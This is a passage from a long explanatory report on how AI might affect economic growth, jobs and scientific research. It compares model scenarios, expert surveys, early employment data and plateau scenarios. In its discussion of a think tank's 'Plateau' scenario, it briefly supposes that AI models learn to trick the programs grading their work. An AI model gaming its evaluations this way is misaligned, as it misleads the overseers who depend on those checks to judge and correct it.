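- **Lost experience.** A programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

The first two omissions could make predicted growth too low, especially after 2030, and the last two make the transition look easier than it would probably be.

Anthropic, which published the study, sells AI and may benefit if businesses expect large gains from it. Korinek leads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), and his co-author Charles Jones also works there. Korinek and colleagues say that the views are their own. They publish their equations, so outsiders can check that the results follow from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions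 for 2030 are right. The researchers don't say how likely any scenario is.

In August 2026, they also surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's main assumptions. The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030. On the hardest task, a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39 percent thought AI would manage it by 2030 and 40 percent thought it never would. When the researchers ran people's answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people had answered every question needed for this calculation. The researchers took several other settings from the substantial scenario, which may partly explain the similarity.

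### What experts expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected usable economic forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers were probably more considered than in most surveys. But only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference to the main results.

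Respondents gave an overall forecast and then forecasts for three levels of AI ability by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
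- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, write prize-worthy books, and complete years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents judged for themselves how widely businesses would then adopt AI. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

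The next table gives the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62 percent when the survey ended. The table groups AI company employees and policy researchers together as AI experts.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
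|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expect labour force participation to fall even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. They forecast a rate of 59.2 percent in 2050 in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues attribute this difference to AI and estimate it at about 10 million jobs. The economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid scenario. Unemployment can be this low while participation falls because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

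The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

### Why the two studies differ

The rapid scenario assumes much more capable AI than the Anthropic model does, but the economists expect much less growth from it. If growth changes steadily between their forecasts for the late 2020s and the late 2040s, GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent higher in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, AI raises GDP by more than that by 2030. (The comparison is rough, because the economists' overall forecast already includes some benefit from AI.)

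Different assumptions about adoption explain much of the difference. NPR reports that Korinek considers the speed of adoption a major factor in AI's economic impact, since even an amazing system has no effect on the economy if nobody uses it. His extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 people will use AI for 60 percent of the work it can do. The surveyed economists expect generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours by then, even if AI progress is rapid. The reason they gave most often for modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips.

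But slow adoption explains the 2030 forecast better than the 2050 one. By 2050, businesses would have had two decades to adopt AI that could already outperform people at most tasks at no greater cost. The economists expect AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by then, yet they forecast growth of only 3.5 percent. Weak links, new regulations or a preference for human services could hold growth down. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have relied too much on the historical growth figures that the survey displayed prominently.

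The public's answers suggest a similar problem. In Karger's survey, people predicted average growth of 2.4 percent for 2025 to 2029. Korinek's respondents described AI progress that would lead to roughly the substantial scenario, in which growth averages about 3.7 percent over the same years. The surveys took place at different times, but many people probably don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy. Alternatively, the model may overestimate how easily AI ability turns into output.

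The studies also disagree about which workers are most at risk. In the Anthropic model, cognitive workers lose and manual workers gain. If AI progress is rapid, the surveyed economists expect the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2050, while business and analytical jobs stay at about 20 percent and care and service jobs grow from 46 to 57 percent. The most obvious reason for the difference is that the rapid scenario includes robots and the Anthropic model doesn't. The 34 percent wage gain for manual workers depends on robots making little progress.

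Neither study shows what superintelligence alone would do. The rapid scenario combines broad automation of ordinary work, such as customer service, with abilities that no person has, such as finishing years of research in days. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth could be thinking mainly of either. To separate the two effects, a survey would need two scenarios in which AI does the same share of work, but at human quality in one and far above it in the other. The difference between the forecasts would be the expected effect of greater ability.

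The survey is also somewhat dated. In July 2026, more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement about AI's economic effects titled "We Must Act Now". Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). People can sign such a statement because they fear an unlikely disaster, so the signatures don't prove that economists' central forecasts have changed. In February, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

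### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Two economists can make different growth forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will be or because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters. They used each economist's low, middle and high forecasts to estimate a full range of outcomes, combined the ranges, and divided the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts. For growth in the five years to 2030, the result was:

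| Source of the spread in forecasts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from the uncertainty each economist reports. Among the differences between economists, those over AI's effects matter about 50 times as much as those over how soon capable AI will arrive.

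Forecasters can disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is and still predict similar economic growth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and Ben gives it 30 percent, but both expect growth of 3.3 percent if it happens and 2.3 percent otherwise. Their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 2.6 percent. If both instead expect 15 percent growth under rapid progress, their overall forecasts become 3.6 and 6.1 percent. Their disagreement about AI progress matters much more in the second case because both expect rapid progress to raise growth far more.

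The surveyed economists are closer to the first case. The 0.3 percent figure is so small partly because they share the belief that even very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth. The figure could be very different for a group that had equally varied views about AI progress but expected such AI to cause explosive growth.

Some of what the calculation counts as disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Each scenario covers a wide range of abilities, so two people can picture different systems from the same description. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents mostly made similar assumptions in their written explanations. The problem is probably worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One respondent may assume that progress stops then, and another that it continues for the next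 20 years.

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". His evidence was the range of published forecasts. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, including 0.07 from Acemoglu, 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 1.5 from Goldman Sachs, and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's model.

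This gap supports Cunningham's view, because the two highest figures come from models in which AI becomes able to do all human work, while most of the low ones come from models in which it takes over only a small part. Acemoglu's calculation, for example, covers 4.6 percent of tasks. If he had assumed full automation, his answer would have been much closer to Korinek and Suh's.

A simple ranking of the estimates would also be misleading, because some are for the United States and others for Europe or the whole world, and some measure GDP while others measure productivity. Several of the low estimates are closely related. An International Monetary Fund study uses Acemoglu's method with nearly the same inputs, and the Penn Wharton estimate shares his assumption that businesses will profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI. If that figure is too low, all three are too low.

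The highest figure is also more a model result than a forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, has said that he doesn't personally expect growth to average 30 percent over the next decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, but much of that gap depends on Epoch's model result.

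Cunningham and Karger are partly answering different questions. Assumptions about AI's abilities explain most of the gap between 0.07 and 30 points, but forecasters still disagree when those abilities are held fixed. When asked about the same rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s and AI experts forecast 5.3 percent. Different views on weak links, which Coey emphasises, may be one reason for this disagreement. Better evidence about AI progress would therefore rule out some published forecasts, but people who expected the same AI could still disagree about whether growth would double.

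### What employment data show so far

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI after generative AI came into wide use, but only limited effects on older workers and in less exposed fields. Wages in the exposed jobs rose meanwhile, which Karger and colleagues consider consistent with companies keeping fewer but more experienced workers.

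It is less clear that AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but Karger and colleagues report that it had little to do with whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. The decline may instead reflect broader changes in demand, in how companies organise work or in the supply of workers.

Karger and colleagues also cite two studies of the wider labour market. Davis (2026) found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, though wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the overall mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. A decline among young workers with little change overall would be expected if companies were adjusting gradually. In the Anthropic model, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times, so an employer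 could shrink its cognitive staff by about 7 percent a year by not replacing those who leave, without dismissing anyone. Young people looking for a first job would notice this long before the national employment figures changed much.

The wider economy shows little sign of a boom. According to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75 percent in the first half of 2026, even though business investment in technology grew at double-digit rates.

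These figures fit a future in which AI has only small effects. They also fit the beginning of a much larger change, as Korinek and colleagues point out, because their three scenarios start from the same place and differ little before 2028. Their equations give the following shares of the economy's work that involves AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
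| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

With AI involved in 1.4 percent of work, the productivity formula gives a total gain of 0.3 to 0.4 percent, too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy. The 1.4 percent starting point is also uncertain. In late 2025, 18 percent of American companies used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues had to guess what share of the work AI could do was actually being done with it. They chose 10 percent. If the true share were 15 percent, AI would already have been involved in 2.1 percent of work in mid-2026, more than the substantial scenario predicts for January 2027.

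An error of that size could hide the differences between the scenarios at the start of 2027. By January 2028, AI would be involved in more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, a difference that surveys of companies and workers should be able to detect.

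## What would each path mean for scientific research?

Scientists use AI more than most other workers do, so research may be one of the first fields where partial automation has visible effects. New discoveries also eventually raise output in other industries.

### The stages of a research project

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks. The table divides it into stages, with invented times, and shows two ways in which AI might help:

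| Stage | Weeks without AI | AI makes reading and analysis 5 times faster | AI makes everything but experiments 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Forming a hypothesis | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Experiments | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Analysis | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Checking | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 46 |

The project becomes 1.4 times faster in the first case and 2.2 times faster in the second. If AI did everything except the experiments instantly, the project would still take 40 weeks, so speeding up the other work can make it at most 100/40 = 2.5 times faster. Halving the experiments in the last column would shorten the project to 26 weeks, making it 3.8 times faster.

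This limit applies to the length of one project. A laboratory with more benches and technicians could run ten projects at once, so science as a whole might speed up by more than 2.5 times if someone paid for the extra capacity. Running projects in parallel helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates how much more science a fixed budget could buy if AI did all the non-physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output would rise 15 to 16 times in some fields that work mainly on computers, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If physical work also made up 40 percent of the cost, a fixed budget could buy at most 2.5 times the output, but a share of 25 to 33 percent would allow three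 to four times. The true gains in laboratory sciences could be lower because the model doesn't fully count equipment and materials. With wide adoption of current AI, the model's estimates are 1.96 times the output in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry.

### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who does 50 hours of work in 43 is working about 1.16 times as fast. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, losing a quarter of them would reduce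 the speed-up to about 1.12.

Codreanu and colleagues found that about 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. One would expect this if AI sped up the early stages most. For example, a laboratory that thinks of 10 hypotheses a year and tests 8 adds 2 to its backlog each year. If AI doubles the hypotheses to 20 but raises the tests only to 9, the backlog grows by 11 a year.

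A growing backlog can help, because the laboratory can now pick the best nine ideas out of 20, but only if a human or an AI can tell which nine are best. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that agents raise for science funders.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates. Hall adds that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. That could exaggerate both the time saved and the backlogs.

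Records of what scientists ask AI to do also suggest partial automation. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In Anthropic's data, generating ideas made up only 4.2 percent of scientific sessions in the ordinary Claude app, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. These shares don't show how valuable each use is, since one good idea can be worth more than a year of faster writing.

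In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 percent of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Of the 528 researchers Anthropic interviewed, about 40 percent thought AI would carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and 16 percent thought it never would. Most of that 16 percent worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well.

### More papers, narrower topics

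Research can grow in volume while covering a narrower range of topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. The difference in output doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's productivity, since productive scientists may have adopted it sooner.

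AI can also draw researchers towards neglected subjects. Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already available.

In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a little automation encourages companies to combine ideas from distant fields, because AI makes unfamiliar fields easier to use. Under some conditions, further automation pushes companies towards smaller, safer steps, because rivals overtake each invention too quickly for a bold project to earn back its cost. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, by contrast, modest AI favours safe research, and only very capable AI favours novel research. Economists therefore can't yet say whether a large automated workforce would explore more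 widely than people do or produce many more papers on the same subjects.

### Fields where checking is cheap

AI has made its most striking scientific progress in mathematics and neighbouring fields. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. It uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified the result, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

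The same month, OpenAI proved how many steps a Fourier transform needs in a standard model of computation. Engineers use this operation constantly, for example to split a sound into its frequencies. Andreas Maier notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that the result comes with a machine-checked proof. People don't have to follow every step of such a proof, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

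Von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, challenged AI companies to do a calculation about colliding particles in a simplified physical theory (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026). Claude completed it within about a month. He chose the problem because researchers knew in principle how to solve it, but it seemed to require too much computation. That makes it a fairly clear case of scaled automation. The network algorithm is harder to classify, because nobody knows whether a few hundred more computer scientists would have found it.

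People often still had to decide what was worth doing. A computer can check whether a theorem is true much more easily than whether it matters. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and it turned up connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) reports that the connections were often correct but unremarkable at first, so he worked with experts to steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields.

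These results are good evidence that AI can now supply important ideas, but weaker evidence about how fast biology will advance, because a biologist who predicts what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Robots could take over some of that work. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Such laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

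### Decades of progress in a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much larger forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei's forecast implies progress about ten times as fast. If every project went through the same stages as before, the parts AI couldn't speed up could take no more than a tenth of the project's original time. If experiments alone took 40 percent, the forecast would fail. AI would therefore have to think quickly and also run many more experiments at once, shorten them, or get more out of each one.

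The forecast doesn't clearly require general superintelligence. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the essay's definition of "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That is close to the threshold for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches the best people at virtually everything. But ordinary human-level researchers might not be enough. Amodei points out that a tiny number of scientists make many of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, a million copies of an average biologist might achieve less than a million copies of an excellent one.

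One critic, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, without arguing why progress would stop there. Amodei responds to this concern in a footnote, where he expects that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The critic is right that a footnote is a weak defence of such an important assumption. If the assumption is wrong, biology might move faster than Amodei predicts, or experiments might turn out to be what limits progress.

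Amodei also says that he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both require progress at least 100 times as fast as normal, but the longer period leaves time for studies that involve waiting. A study that follows patients for three years can lead to a second and a third within a decade, but even the first can't be finished within a year, however intelligent the researchers are.

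In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly forecast a century of progress in a decade for technology as a whole, but they rely more explicitly on numbers of researchers. They expect this acceleration once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI doesn't improve itself, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, says the cognitive labour AI can supply is growing more than twentyfold a year.

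A rough calculation shows how much research such a century would take. Korinek and colleagues use an equation in which the growth rate of technology, *g*, depends on research input, *R*, and the level of technology, *A*:

*g* ∝ *R* / *A*^2.86

The exponent of 2.86 reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Technology normally grows by about 1.67 percent a year in this model, so after a century it reaches about 5.3 times its starting level.

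1. To keep up the normal pace for a century, research input has to grow by a factor of 5.3^2.86, or about 120.
2. To fit the same progress into a decade, each advance has to come ten times as quickly, so research input has to reach about 1,200 times its present level.
3. Anything that grows twentyfold a year grows 1,200-fold in less than two and a half years.

The third step is the weakest, because *R* includes laboratories as well as thinking. If thinking and experiments mattered equally, and laboratories didn't expand at all, cognitive labour would have to grow by a factor of 1,200 squared, or about 1.4 million. That would take a little under five years at the same rate. But if research can't advance faster than its experiments allow, no amount of thinking is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast therefore doesn't require superhuman insight, but it does require either many more experiments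 or researchers who can learn much more from each one.

### Why one model finds almost no effect by 2030

In the Anthropic Institute's economic model, by contrast, the additional ideas that AI-assisted research produces raise labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

Korinek and colleagues assume that society spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI. AI therefore raises research input by the same percentage as GDP, which is 32 percent in the extreme scenario at the start of 2030. The equation above implies that this would raise the growth rate of technology from 1.67 percent to at most about 2.2 percent a year. Most of the rise in GDP comes late, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. If research input stayed 32 percent higher, the stock would eventually be about 10 percent larger,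 but that would take decades.

The short time horizon explains part of this result. If research input had doubled overnight in mid-2026 and stayed twice as high as it would otherwise have been, technology would, by the same equation, be only about 5 percent more advanced by 2030, compared with 27 percent in the long run. With a tenfold increase instead, technology would be about 35 percent more advanced by 2030. The modest rise in research input therefore matters at least as much as the early end date.

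Research input rises only slightly in the model because the model assumes that research, like the rest of the economy, includes many physical tasks that AI can't do. A company that ran millions of AI researchers would do far more thinking per experiment, but the model doesn't include the option of concentrating AI on research in this way.

The model also leaves out a feedback loop that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include in theirs, in which research improves AI itself. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so they don't represent rival schools of thought. He and his co-authors say the Anthropic Institute's figure is probably a lower bound. The figure is a reasonable guide to the next few years if AI helps research about as much as it helps other work, but not to what would happen if AI could do nearly all research.

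### Could a superintelligence do without experiments?

A million copies of a good biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. People disagree about whether a far more capable system would have to wait as long. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists need time to run experiments, companies need time to set up supplies of specialised materials, and new products have to comply with regulations. Others expect better theory, simulation and design to make many experiments unnecessary.

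Greater ability could change some parts of research but not others. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month because the bacteria grow slowly.

- A small laboratory that tests one compound at a time will need about 500 tests on average, which take over 40 years.
- A huge automated laboratory can test all 1,000 at once and finish in a month.
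- A cleverer researcher can test mixtures. With half of the compounds in each mixture, chosen so that every compound appears in a different combination of mixtures, ten tests are enough. The researcher can run them side by side and also finish in a month, provided the compounds don't interfere with one another.

Quantity and cleverness are therefore partly interchangeable. The large laboratory needs 100 times as many tests as the clever researcher, which matters little if tests are cheap but a great deal if each one costs $1 million. Even a superintelligence would need at least ten yes-or-no tests if it had no idea which compound works. To use fewer, it would need knowledge that rules out some compounds in advance. If its theory left only eight candidates, three tests would be enough.

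AI has already replaced some slow scientific work. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without a long laboratory study, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, which replaced the entire numerical weather forecasting process with AI. Neither system is a superintelligence, so a much more capable one could presumably replace slow work on many other problems.

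AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest breakthroughs so far tend to come in fields that already have good data. A study cited by Bazzichi and colleagues found that AI sped up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty. The study dates from 2021 and is weak evidence about current AI, but the result makes sense, since the most novel drugs have the fewest past experiments to learn from. A superintelligence would probably learn more from old data than people do, but it couldn't recover unmeasured facts unless they followed from something already known.

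The difficulty is greatest when the research question involves time. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, an AI system that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin did work in hours that would normally take a research team weeks or months. But finding out whether such a drug protects people's sight for ten years requires either waiting ten years or finding an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. A superintelligence might find that sign in old medical records and stored blood samples, but doctors and regulators would still have to decide whether to trust it, and they might reasonably ask for a trial anyway.

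Better judgement could help even if trials never got faster. Suppose a trial takes eight years and nine out of ten drugs fail. A system that could pick the successful drugs in advance would get ten times as many useful medicines from the same number of trials. That would match the tenfold acceleration in Amodei's forecast, but the first of those medicines would still take eight years to arrive.

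## Could automation stop short of superintelligence?

AI might do most human work at roughly human quality for decades, or only until a company finishes its next few models. Scaled automation would last if AI stopped improving, or if people agreed not to build anything far more capable than themselves. Slow adoption by institutions could also keep AI's effects gradual, but one company might then have a superintelligence while hospitals and courts were still adopting earlier models.

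### If AI stops improving

British government departments test their policies against five scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sorts them by what AI can do by 2030:

| Scenario | AI's ability by 2030 | Economy | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal gain | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Modest gain | Considerable losses |
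| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Boom | Some losses, many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Productivity soars, but profits mostly go abroad | AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth | Widespread losses |

Every scenario except Take-Off is a form of scaled automation, with superhuman skill in some fields. Even in Take-Off, AI clearly reaches only the level of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but businesses use it much more in Open Frontier. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ mainly in whether people stay involved in most tasks. These contrasts illustrate how much can depend on the share of work automated, but they aren't evidence of this, because the planners chose the levels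 of ability, adoption and job loss separately. The planners also don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because chips are scarce, current AI designs reach their limits, and many specialised jobs provide too little good training data. AI writes nearly all code, and many office workers manage several agents, but skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive judgements. A market correction in 2028 temporarily slows British growth but doesn't cause a recession. If businesses never overcome the obstacles to adoption, AI's economic effect by 2040 could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s.

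The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also sets out five scenarios in *The future of AI*. They differ in whether automated research leads to rapid gains or progress levels off into narrower systems, and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI. In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good data, and models learn to trick the programs that grade their work. In one ending, AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants and research tools, and the slower pace gives them time to adapt. In the "Big AI" scenario, agents greatly raise productivity but still need human oversight, and a few companies control them.

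Plateau's story starts in mid-2025, so some of it can already be checked. In the scenario, analysts call an American recession overwhelmingly likely, and by late 2026 progress has levelled off and investors have largely stopped funding larger models. In reality, American businesses kept investing heavily in technology, the economy kept growing, and progress at Anthropic probably sped up. Plateau's agents also struggle with long tasks, but METR found that by February 2026 real agents could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time.

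Plateau also assumes that each field needs its own automatic grader and that skill in one field doesn't carry over well to others. That assumption has held up better, since AI is still strongest where a computer can check the answer. Progress could therefore still slow in fields where nobody can build a good grader.

Slow Burn is harder to check because its slowdown comes after 2028. But in the scenario, AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030, which already looks too pessimistic for mathematics. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the mathematical world as in disarray over the proof. The proof doesn't refute Slow Burn, because the scenario allows for AI that beats experts where answers are easy to verify.

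The best reason to expect a plateau is that much of AI's progress has come from using more chips, energy and data, and none of these can keep growing at recent rates forever. If ideas also get harder to find and automated researchers can't keep up, the research feedback loop will fade. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded to such predictions by saying that developers had overcome every supposed barrier to deep learning within a couple of years. He considers AI's need for large amounts of data the strongest remaining candidate, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where a company can generate huge amounts of data itself.

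This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts that AI will hit a particular wall at a particular date. It is weaker evidence that no wall exists, especially if companies got past earlier ones partly by spending much more. If AI did plateau at roughly human level, its abilities would be uneven, because it has already far surpassed people in some fields but not in others.

Both sets of scenarios allow for a plateau to end. In Plateau's other ending, a huge training run succeeds in 2027 and agents suddenly become much more reliable. The Government Office for Science warns that a new design could end a slowdown in the 2030s and catch institutions off guard.

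A plateau would not stop automation either. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its mid-2026 level, it would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. Businesses would still be learning to use it, and the cost of running it would probably keep falling.

### If institutions set the pace

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still "normal" in their sense. They contrast this view with one that treats AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

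The two returned to the subject in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who want AI to fit around existing professions and rules.

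Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials would delay new cures, but think this argument is incomplete because regulators could change how trials work or accept more testing by computer simulation. On this view, the pace of change depends partly on political choices.

These claims are about AI's effects, and they could be true however capable AI becomes. If hospitals took ten years to adopt a superintelligence, their patients would notice only gradual change even though the superintelligence already existed.

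Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's ability on tasks with checkable answers and its ability on open-ended ones. They plan to test this regularly by giving AI agents long, messy projects. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers that leading agents had written.

That is useful evidence against the view that AI can already replace researchers. It is weaker evidence on whether AI can speed them up, since an agent that can't write a good paper alone may still do much of the work on one. It is also evidence about particular models, and the next round of tests could overturn it. Even then, the claim about slow institutions would still hold, because a hospital doesn't change its procedures faster when an AI writes a better paper.

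The main reason to doubt that institutions will hold AI at human level is that they slow some organizations more than others. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research within days, and slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, doesn't delay its next model. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the reverse.

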